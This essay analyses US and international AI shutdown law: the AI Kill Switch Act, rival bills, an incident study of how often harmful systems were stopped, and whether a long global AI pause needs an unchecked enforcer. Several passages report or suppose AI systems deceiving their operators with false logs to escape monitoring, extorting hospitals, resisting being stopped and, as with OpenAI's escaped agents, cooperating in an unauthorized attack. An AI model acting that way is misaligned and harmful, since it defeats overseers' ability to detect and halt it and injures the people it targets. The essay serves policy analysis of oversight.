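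If more such incidents are coming, officials without a statute will realistically have to improvise. Perez also wants the law in place before anyone needs it, and the June order against Anthropic is good evidence for doing so. Officials stretched a law about exports, had no threshold for using it and gave at least four accounts of what would end the pause. Even in its current form, the AI Kill Switch Act would have required them to act proportionately, report to Congress and answer a petition. A law written during a crisis would probably be worse, since few legislators would insist on an expiry date in the week after a disaster.

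But this bill would not have prevented what happened in June. Outside researchers who get past a model's safeguards do not cause any of the four covered incidents, so the Secretary could not have used the bill's new power. The Commerce Department could still have sent the same export-control letter. Leaving that improvised power in place weakens the argument that the bill would replace improvisation with law. Congress could address this by requiring any order that effectively shuts down an AI, under any statute, to meet the bill's conditions.

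Perez reports that the bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure and that five advocacy groups endorsed it. In November, *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) still listed it among the proposals Congress was considering.

### Other proposals in Washington and California

Kyler describes several rival bills only in outline. The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models and would override certain state laws. If those laws included a California shutdown power, the Act would remove the state's safeguards along with that power, so the details of the federal power would matter a great deal.

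The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safeguards. The department would therefore control how long the pause lasted, and it would have little reason to declare the danger solved, because that danger is why it would exist. The SAFE AI Act, which includes a targeted emergency authority, has so far appeared only in outline.

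Under another federal framework, a developer could release its model if officials did nothing, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the model would stay off. The framework would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. The Institute warns that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. A developer would therefore benefit from keeping CAISI short of staff, while a Homeland Security Secretary with a grudge against a developer could use the Kill Switch Act to keep its model off by not responding to the developer.

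The California governor's recommendation of 18 November is narrower than the AI Kill Switch Act in some ways. For example, the state could act only if the company had refused to contain its own system. This condition is valuable because it gives the company a chance to try a milder measure first, and outsiders can usually tell whether it has refused. But the recommendation is not a bill, and reports of it don't mention an expiry date or a requirement for an outside body to agree.

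Perez's own proposal would let the responsible agency order cloud companies, hosting services and operators of the gateways between AI agents and their tools to cut off a particular activity, but only if the danger was serious and imminent. Each order would have to give reasons, identify what must stop, limit disruption to other users and set conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

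| | What permits an order | When it ends | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | When the Secretary or a court ends it | The same Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| California's recommendation | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | When the state finds the imminent danger over | A court, while the company complies |
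| Perez's proposal | Serious, imminent harm | After a short fixed period, unless renewed on new evidence | Prompt review by a body still to be chosen |

Perez's orders are the hardest to prolong but reach the most people. A cloud company that hosts thousands of businesses has little reason to fight for one of them, so it might resist an official with a pretext less than Larkfield would. The requirement to identify the activity and spare other users helps only if the affected business, not just the cloud company, can ask for the review. Perez would give that right to all "affected parties".

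He also discusses processors that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorization. These would stop a system that nobody can reach in time. But whoever issued the renewals could pause any AI company by doing nothing, without declaring an emergency or giving a reason that a court could examine.

### What existing instruments provide

The main federal document on frontier AI, Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026, does not authorize anyone to stop a model. It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. It divides security tasks among Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the Treasury and two White House offices without naming a leader. Perez's list of these agencies omits the Commerce Department, which issued the export-control letter soon after the order.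 The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September, is also voluntary. It recommends audits but has no provision for halting a system.

Some states require companies to report dangers but give officials no power to act on the reports. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the California office can only receive the report.

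Of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, only seven had a binding stopping requirement, meaning that they let a public authority order a halt, made a private party carry one out, or required the system to be built so that someone could halt it. The seven were the European Union's AI Act, two laws in South Korea, two sets of rules in China, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law, the only American one that qualified, requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has altered a model so that it no longer labels its output as AI-made.

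The figure of seven in forty slightly understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company commitments, which can hardly be binding in the same way. Counting the chatbot laws as one and leaving out the nine gives seven in nineteen. Perez also excludes rules for particular industries. Texas, for instance, must suspend or restrict a self-driving vehicle's authorization if the vehicle isn't safe to operate. It matters more that none of the seven specifies who may authorize a system's return or on what evidence.

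**The European Union.** Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a request is close to an order. For other dangerous systems, a national authority first gives the operator up to 15 working days to correct the problem and intervenes only if the operator does not. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control, which only the people operating the system may use.

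Perez regards this as a weakness, and it is one against a fast-moving agent. It also makes the European powers harder to abuse than the American proposals, because most of the European powers keep the finding, the notice and the milder measure. The Commission's power over general-purpose models deserves more scrutiny, because the Commission can use it to take a product off the market in 27 countries at once.

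Since 2020, the head of any central government agency in South Korea has been able to ask a developer or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company may have to obey an order it cannot carry out.

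Perez doubts that a power spread over the whole government could work in an emergency. The design also handles the risk of abuse strangely. Any agency head can use the power, and the article sets no time limit, but its trigger is narrower than the American ones because an official can't cite economic damage or an unintended goal. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

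**Vietnam and China.** Perez finds that Vietnam divides responsibilities most fully. After a serious incident, the developer must repair, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension "when necessary". China's rules let regulators order a company to suspend a service, usually after warnings and a chance to correct the fault. They grew out of controls on what people may publish, and the 2023 rules require providers to stop generating illegal content. Because officials already decide which content is illegal, they can silence a model without an emergency power.

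### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's incident study is the best available evidence on whether missing law is the problem. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near-harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then each coded the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental. In 972 of the 1,213 that were left, nothing stopped the system.

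Perez defines a stop narrowly. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall hit and bruised a small child, then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. A looser definition would lower the 80 percent figure.

Of the 241 systems that were stopped, companies withdrew 76, agencies stopped 58 and courts stopped 41. Cloud and platform companies cut off 34, and built-in technical cutoffs stopped only 32. Agencies and courts stopped 99 systems between them under existing laws, few of which dealt with AI emergencies.

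Perez judged that a stop had been possible in principle in 632 of the 972 cases without one, but that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. Those totals seem to support a bill that creates new authority. Among agentic systems, however, the kind that most worries Lieu, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. On this evidence, the most useful part of the AI Kill Switch Act is the duty to build a working off-switch, rather than the emergency order. The duty is also much harder to abuse, since it applies to every covered company in advance and takes nobody's product away.

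These 35 cases are weak evidence, however. Of the 30 agentic systems without the technology to stop them, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Only two incidents in the whole set involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a San Francisco police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data also end before the summer of 2026.

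The coding is another source of doubt. The two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and overruled them in five. The large number of missing laws also depends heavily on the convention of treating deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, which each model cited in more than 300 of the 506 cases. When Perez tested part of this by recoding 78 disputed cases as technical, the legal share fell from 80 to 68 percent. The finding that most harmful systems kept running is more reliable, since about 83 percent did so among the cases that both models coded identically throughout.

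### Why the government might slow a company but fail to unplug a machine

Two recent publications seem to contradict each other about what the US government can do without a new law.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) reports that cutting the power would be harder and slower than many experts assume.

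The paper treats cutting the power as the last of six steps. The first five, in order, are detecting the problem, disconnecting the system from its network and accounts, having the developer shut down the model, having the data center's operator shut down the building, and forcing internet companies to cut the system's connections. Each step can fail. For instance, the developer can't shut down copies on computers it doesn't control.

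In the researchers' example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Officials who wanted to cut the electricity would first have to find the machines. Backup power kept data centers running in two recent cases when they lost their connection to the grid. If the firms involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic legal route is through the courts, which takes time. The researchers acknowledge that the approach fails against an agent that can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can issue an order. They also do not consider threats to civilization, because officials might ignore the law in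 such a case.

The AI Kill Switch Act would help very little in this example. The mid-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million from its agent, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The original developer is probably large enough to be covered, but it has no control over the adapted agent. The Secretary could give orders only to the developer, which couldn't carry them out, and would have no power over the data center or the utility. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

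Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are much more confident. They think the US government could already make American companies slow frontier development, with essentially no preparation. Their simplest option is a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. They acknowledge that some of their other proposals might need Congress to act.

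They don't identify a law that would authorize such an order. In the comments on the AI Futures Project blog, one reader objects that no such law exists. The reader says the most likely candidates are IEEPA, the emergency statute behind the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down, and the Defense Production Act. Congress designed the second to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centers produce less would be new and would reverse its purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the president might avoid this problem by reserving the computing power for a government project, but that too is disputed. The reader estimates that a proper statute and the rules under it would take four to six years.

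The reader is probably right about the statutes but too pessimistic about the timing. The June letter took Anthropic's models offline within hours, despite its doubtful legal basis. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest when it delayed GPT-5.6 later that month, and that the government had only voluntary agreements to rely on. As another reader replies, officials have been giving AI companies orders all year with little legal authority.

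Both claims can be true because they concern different targets and different meanings of "could". Lifland and colleagues are writing about a few large companies with known addresses, government contracts and a lot to lose. Under pressure, such a company can slow its training over days or weeks, and it will often obey an order that it might have defeated in court. Colgan and colleagues ask what officials could lawfully do within hours when that pressure wouldn't work, because the machine is in a building they may not have found and its owner doesn't know that anything is wrong.

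The United States government can informally stop the AI companies most willing to cooperate, with no findings, deadline or review, but it may be unable to stop a system that nobody controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would do little about either problem. To address the first, Congress would have to put conditions on the informal power, including the letters and requests that officials already use. To address the second, it would have to require data centers, cloud companies and utilities to prepare before an emergency, for example by knowing whose systems they host and practicing how to isolate them. Neither change requires giving one official a new power to declare an emergency, though officials may still need such a power against a data center that refuses to act.

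## Whether a long worldwide pause needs an authority too strong to check

Officials may struggle to find and stop an AI system that nobody controls, even inside their own country. A worldwide pause would require doing this in every country, perhaps for decades. Some critics argue that only a tyranny could manage it.

### From cheap computing to a police state

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this argument in a 2023 debate about pausing AI. He said a country that broke a global pause could become enormously rich, because advanced AI could do most of the work that people do. Governments have failed to abolish tax havens, he noted, even though a tax haven gains far less by refusing to cooperate. He concluded that a lasting pause would probably need a world government, which might have to fight countries that refused to join.

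That government would also have to watch more people every year. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, a decade of progress might cancel the increase. Better training methods also reduce how much computing a model needs. They come largely from small experiments and published papers, so stopping them would mean policing what researchers write. The government would end up watching nearly everyone and having more force than any state, and no rival could check it.

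Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He meant legal restrictions that "prevent the proliferation of advanced AI for more than 10 years" beyond what would happen under laissez-faire, and that "have no fixed, predictable expiration date", though they need not last forever. Advanced AI meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He gave no number for the chance of tyranny, and he called the step from a long pause to a police state uncertain.

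Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the same debate, thought a global pause was very unlikely and that a partial one would push AI work into countries with looser rules. If governments did achieve a global pause, she thought the machinery to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. These two dangers don't apply at full strength together, because a pause that failed by letting AI work move elsewhere would not need a world government.

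### How the danger spreads to smaller owners

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 of today's best chips, and better methods halve this number every year. Both figures are assumptions, and the last column is a guess.

| Years into the pause | Chips needed | Who might own that many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | A few companies and governments |
| 5 | 3,125 | Hundreds of firms and universities |
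| 10 | 98 | Many thousands of small businesses |
| 15 | 3 | Anyone with a well-paid job |

The table counts today's chips. If chips' value for money also kept doubling every two and a half years, as Belrose says it did from 2006 to 2021, it would be 16 times higher after ten years. About six new chips would then do the work of the 98.

The requirement might halve faster or slower than this. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, cites an estimate of one halving every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. He expects a pause to slow the rate, because fewer people would work on the problem and they would have less computing power for experiments. If the rate slowed to one halving every four years, the requirement would take twenty years instead of five to fall to 3,125 chips. The argument that a long pause must lead to tyranny therefore depends heavily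 on the halving rate, which the pause itself would change.

A government can also watch many people without ruling them unchecked. Tax authorities in democracies know almost everyone's income, but courts and elections limit what they do with it. A worldwide enforcer would be more dangerous mainly because nobody would be independent of it. If governments kept their own armies and could leave the arrangement, they would probably abandon the pause before they accepted a police state. Matthew Barnett allows that his argument could be read as showing that a very long pause would fail in this way. That is a serious objection to relying on such a pause, but a failed pause is much less frightening than a permanent tyranny.

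### Why some people would take the risk

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that extreme surveillance might be necessary. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn no black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, for example, a few people among billions would do it, and punishing them afterward would not save their victims. Only very effective policing could stop them in advance, and Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones that sends its recordings to monitoring stations.

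Bostrom does not recommend the collar. He warns that a ready-made system of total surveillance is a risk even if nobody intends to misuse it, and he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use. But his argument is also a problem for opponents of a pause. If three chips will one day be enough to build something catastrophic, governments will want to know what everyone does with three chips, whether or not there was a pause. Without a pause, that day would probably come sooner. Opponents can reply that more advanced AI would supply defenses by then, or that AI built with so few chips will turn out to be fairly safe. Much of the dispute about tyranny is about whether those two predictions are right.

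In 2023 Matthew Barnett thought the evidence for catastrophe was too abstract to justify a police state, although he would have preferred one to a clearly imminent AI disaster. Some of the evidence has since become more concrete, because OpenAI's escaped agents showed that AI systems can cooperate in an unauthorized attack. That is much weaker evidence that they would exterminate anyone.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher argue for a long halt. They belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default if developers build it soon. Their main request is more modest. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical equipment, laws and institutions that would let the world stop dangerous AI work if it decided to. Its use could begin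 with an emergency response to an immediate danger, followed by a pause of months or years and then a moratorium that might last decades.

They concede that someone could abuse the Off Switch for authoritarian ends, but argue that the alternatives are worse. If one country won the race to superintelligence and then halted everybody else, its power over the world would be close to absolute. Under a treaty with the same duties for every member, several states would enforce the halt together. They rate the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium under their plan, high if the US government races ahead alone, and medium if governments carry on much as they do now. By these ratings, a coordinated halt would not reduce the danger of tyranny compared with today's course, but it would reduce the danger of losing control of AI from high to low.

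They suggest that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might hold the Off Switch, but leave the choice as an open research question. That choice matters more than almost anything else in the plan, because an American president holding an Off Switch for the whole world is much of what Belrose fears.

In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a pause now, proposes restricting only the largest general models and tracking sales of the chips that train them. It would avoid putting AI development in a single organization, which it calls a single point of failure. Countries that broke the rules of a treaty would normally face economic sanctions, and in extreme cases perhaps military force. PauseAI thinks private groups could not secretly gather enough computing power until at least a decade after the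 largest companies can build human-level AI.

These replies work better for the first ten years than for the next twenty. If smaller machines become enough to build dangerous AI, tracking large chip sales will no longer be enough. PauseAI also supports a pause on developing better training methods, and admits that this would be harder to enforce because software is harder to trace than hardware. One of its proposed limits would cover any model expected to exceed GPT-4, which was released in 2023, so the pause would now apply to work that many ordinary companies do.

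The remaining argument for a pause is that, without one, AI concentrates power, as in the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Carlsmith notes that even governments unworried about losing control of AI might join a pause to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. A pause could also give legislatures and courts time to adapt. This is a good argument for a pause that keeps power divided among several governments and companies, but a poor one for a pause that one country enforces with the world's most powerful AI, since that country would then have the supremacy that other governments fear.

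### A few years or a few decades

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to slow AI but doubts that a global pause could last for decades. He is fairly hopeful about rules within one country, where an agency can approve or stop a model without building any itself. He compares this to aviation, where the regulator certifies aircraft but has no aircraft business.

He finds this separation much harder to keep between rival countries. To show its next model is safe, an American company might have to reveal its methods to an international body, and some of its staff might pass them to China. The obvious solutions are to share everything or merge the competing projects into one. A merged project would hold both the strongest AI and the authority to stop everyone else's. A long pause could therefore produce an unchecked authority even without mass surveillance, because no neutral body could do the checking.

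Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce a pause for at least a few years mostly by controlling computing power. Advanced chips come from a small number of suppliers, and large data centers are hard to hide. Secret research is a bigger problem. If the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a hidden project with a tenth of a paused rival's computing power would match the rival in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would match it in about four and a half. He describes the surveillance needed to rule out such projects as "extremely scary in itself". But he expects the most valuable safety research to come in the early years of a pause, so even a pause of a few years could achieve much of its purpose.

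Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favors short pauses, but for a different reason. He considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If safe superintelligence could cure aging, each year of delay would deprive many of them of a very long life. In most versions of his model, the best delay ranges from nothing to a few years, and preferably begins once developers have a system they can test. The best delay is much longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

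Carlsmith objects that this leaves out future generations and probably overstates how fast people are dying. He would accept a longer delay, but not an unlimited one. He assumes that disasters unrelated to AI have a 0.1 percent chance each year of destroying humanity's future, and that about 0.75 percent of people die each year. Depending on which of these losses one counts, another year of delay has to reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. If safety research stalled, the delay would no longer meet this test, even though AI was still dangerous. By this test, PauseAI is wrong to say that work should resume once developers can build "provably safe" AI. They might never meet that standard, and the pause would then continue long after it had stopped doing much good.

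Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Several come from weak enforcement. Work could move underground or to less cooperative states, treaty members could cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Others come from strong enforcement. The control apparatus could push the world toward totalitarianism, or a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban.

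A pause could also exempt the military, come so early that people refuse a later one, or add paperwork without improving safety. It might cause a recession, and it would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced. Campaigning for a pause might itself do harm by making governments race harder or turning some supporters violent. AI companies might unite against safety researchers, and if no disaster followed, people would stop listening to those who had warned of one.

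The list shows that drafters cannot fix everything by making enforcement stronger or weaker. It does not show that pausing is a bad idea, because Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on it, and an equally long list of ways to fail without a pause would be easy to write. He also explains how a pause might continue even though nobody wants it to be permanent. Each time a date set for lifting it arrives, the people in charge may feel that it is too soon, and their successors may feel the same. Competition normally prevents this, but a single world body with wide discretion would have no competitor.

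### Treaty bodies and their votes

A treaty body could decide on a pause by vote, but a badly chosen voting rule can let one country keep the pause in place. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) vetoes them. In August 1990 it imposed sanctions with no end date on Iraq for invading Kuwait. Ending them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, and the United States made clear that it would not allow that while Saddam Hussein was in power. Most of the sanctions remained until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed him.

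An AI pause of the same kind could start only if none of the five permanent members vetoed it, but afterward any one of them could veto ending it. A country that was behind in AI might do this to catch up in secret, and one that was ahead might do it to keep its lead. If the pause instead expired each year unless renewed by a new resolution, any one of the five could end it by vetoing the renewal.

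The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better model. If its members cannot agree unanimously to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, they can tighten them by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. This prevents either group from outvoting the other without giving any country a veto.

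Suppose twelve countries join an AI treaty, and four of them have most of the world's computing power. Starting a pause requires votes from at least three of those four and at least five of the other eight. The pause lapses each year unless the same majority renews it. No single country can start, prolong or end the pause by its vote, but any two of the computing powers can end it by refusing to renew it. This would be a drawback if those two were the most reckless. It would also mean that nobody could maintain a worldwide pause against the wishes of half the countries able to build the most dangerous systems.

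A country that loses the vote can still leave the treaty. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. If a country with a lot of computing power left an AI treaty, the remaining members could give up the pause, impose sanctions or attack the country's data centers. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons would be so dangerous that in practice the members could use force only against weaker states.

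Letting major powers leave the pause is unfair and may ruin it, but it is also the main protection against a world tyranny. An authority that could force the United States or China to stay in would need more power than either country has, so no one could check it.

How much force a treaty needs depends on how much its members want to cheat. In an example from Carlsmith, a country believes the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if it races alone, 60 percent if only its rival races, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the country expects its rival to race, it has a reason to race too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, racing would add 40 points to the risk, so it may hold back without anyone forcing it. Inspections that show the rival is holding back could then replace much of the enforcement. They would not be enough if one government thought the danger was imaginary, because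 it would race whatever the inspectors found.

### Rivals who inspect each other

Two rivals can also enforce a pause without a central body. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each side's inspectors visited the other's sites for thirteen years. The treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

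Bostrom sketches something similar for AI. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centers were idle. Both governments would have to agree to start the pause, but either could end it by withdrawing. Expelling the inspectors would give the other side some warning.

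Inspectors might miss a lot. Barnett and Scher warn that some AI chips may sit inside military sites that no government wants to open. Research into better methods can be done without a conspicuous building. The treaty banning biological weapons had no effective inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program of these weapons for years after joining it.

Mutual inspection also protects the two governments from each other more than it protects their citizens. Once small machines become dangerous, each government will want the other to watch its own population closely. Washington and Beijing might then press each other to increase surveillance, and both countries could become police states without a world government.

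### Chips with several keys

Some proposals would build the limits into the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of measures to prevent training runs above a certain amount of computing. One is a cap on the calculations a chip may perform. Another allows a chip to connect only to a fixed group of others, so that nobody can build a huge cluster from small purchases. A third is a license that must be renewed to keep the chip working, as with the processors Perez discusses. The proposal would support these locks with a register of who owns which chips, checks on buyers, and controls on production and export.

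A single office that renewed these licenses for the whole world would be a clear example of an authority too strong to check. Shared keys could reduce this danger. Suppose five states each hold a key, and the chips stop only when four of them sign an order. No state can then switch off a rival's chips alone. But if four must also sign to switch the chips back on, any two states can keep them off after the other three want to resume. It would be better for the order to lapse after 90 days unless four states sign again.

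A major power that left would still have its chips, but the other four states would have just enough keys to switch them off, which would give them leverage without bombing anyone. The same arrangement would give a cautious government a strong reason not to buy such chips, or to learn how to remove the locks before announcing its exit. If all five had to sign instead, the departing power could block any order. Barnett and Scher point out that countries could eventually manufacture their own chips, so the leverage would probably fade.

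If a manufacturer or a spy agency had built in a secret master key, one government would control a system that five appeared to share. To rule this out, inspectors from every key-holding state would have to examine the design and the factory. A lock that only stops chips from being linked into huge clusters is safer than one that can turn a chip off completely, because hospitals could keep running existing models during a dispute between governments.

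| Design | Who triggers | Who lifts | If a major power withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council order with no end date | Nine of fifteen members, without a veto | The same, so any permanent member can prevent it | A permanent member can defy the order and veto any punishment |
| Treaty vote in two groups | Eight of twelve, with a majority of each group | Lapses each year without the same majority | The others give up, impose sanctions or fight |
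| Mutual inspection | Both governments | Either government | The pause ends for both |
| Chips with five keys | Four states | Lapses after 90 days unless four sign again | The other four can switch off its chips, for a while |

Countries could also combine these designs. A treaty body might vote on the pause while rivals inspect each other's data centers and the chips limit what a violator can do between inspections. No country has yet tried any of this with AI.

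### A national pause of months and a global one of decades

The argument about tyranny has little force against a one-year pause inside the United States. At the assumed rate, a dangerous training run would still take 50,000 chips after a year, so officials would only have to watch a few companies. American courts and voters would keep whatever power they have now, and other countries would stay outside American control. Whoever held the power to pause could still use it on a pretext or to favor a company, but these are ordinary abuses of national power. Matthew Barnett himself was undecided about brief pauses.

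The bigger problem with a short national pause is that other countries keep developing AI. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves little time for a pause. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States might stop first and use its lead to negotiate an international halt, but they do not expect a halt by the United States alone to be stable for long.

A short pause may also turn into a long one. In March 2011, after the nuclear accident at Fukushima, Germany suspended its older nuclear reactors for three months. Parliament then voted to give up nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. Matthew Barnett uses this case to show how a temporary moratorium can become permanent. The case supports his point, but it does not show a slide toward tyranny, because German legislators made the decision openly and a later parliament could have reversed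 it with some difficulty.

A global pause of several years looks possible without an authority too strong to check, if the major powers want it. Even after five years at the assumed rate, a dangerous project would need thousands of chips in a building that inspectors could find. Governments might extend this period by freezing the production of better training chips, which would require monitoring a few factories rather than millions of people. Old chips would remain a problem, because after ten years 98 of them would be enough for a dangerous project.

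If AI methods kept improving during a pause meant to last for decades, its supporters would eventually have to choose among searching small businesses and homes, restricting research and publication, or letting the pause fail. They might avoid that choice if progress in methods nearly stopped, or if new defenses made cheap AI less dangerous, but nobody can promise either. The tyranny argument is strongest against a pause this long, because the pressure for intrusive enforcement would grow just as people had become used to obeying the enforcer.

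That power could grow quietly, through a technical change to a threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise the computing threshold quickly, and they cite European rules that let the Commission update such figures without a full parliamentary vote. Speed helps when a new method suddenly makes small clusters dangerous. But lowering a limit from 3,000 chips to 100 would extend an inspector's authority from data centers to thousands of small firms. A treaty could instead let inspectors enter only sites with at least 3,000 chips and require each member's legislature to approve any lower limit. At the assumed rate, legislators would face that vote after about five years, when most of the people affected would still be free to argue against it.
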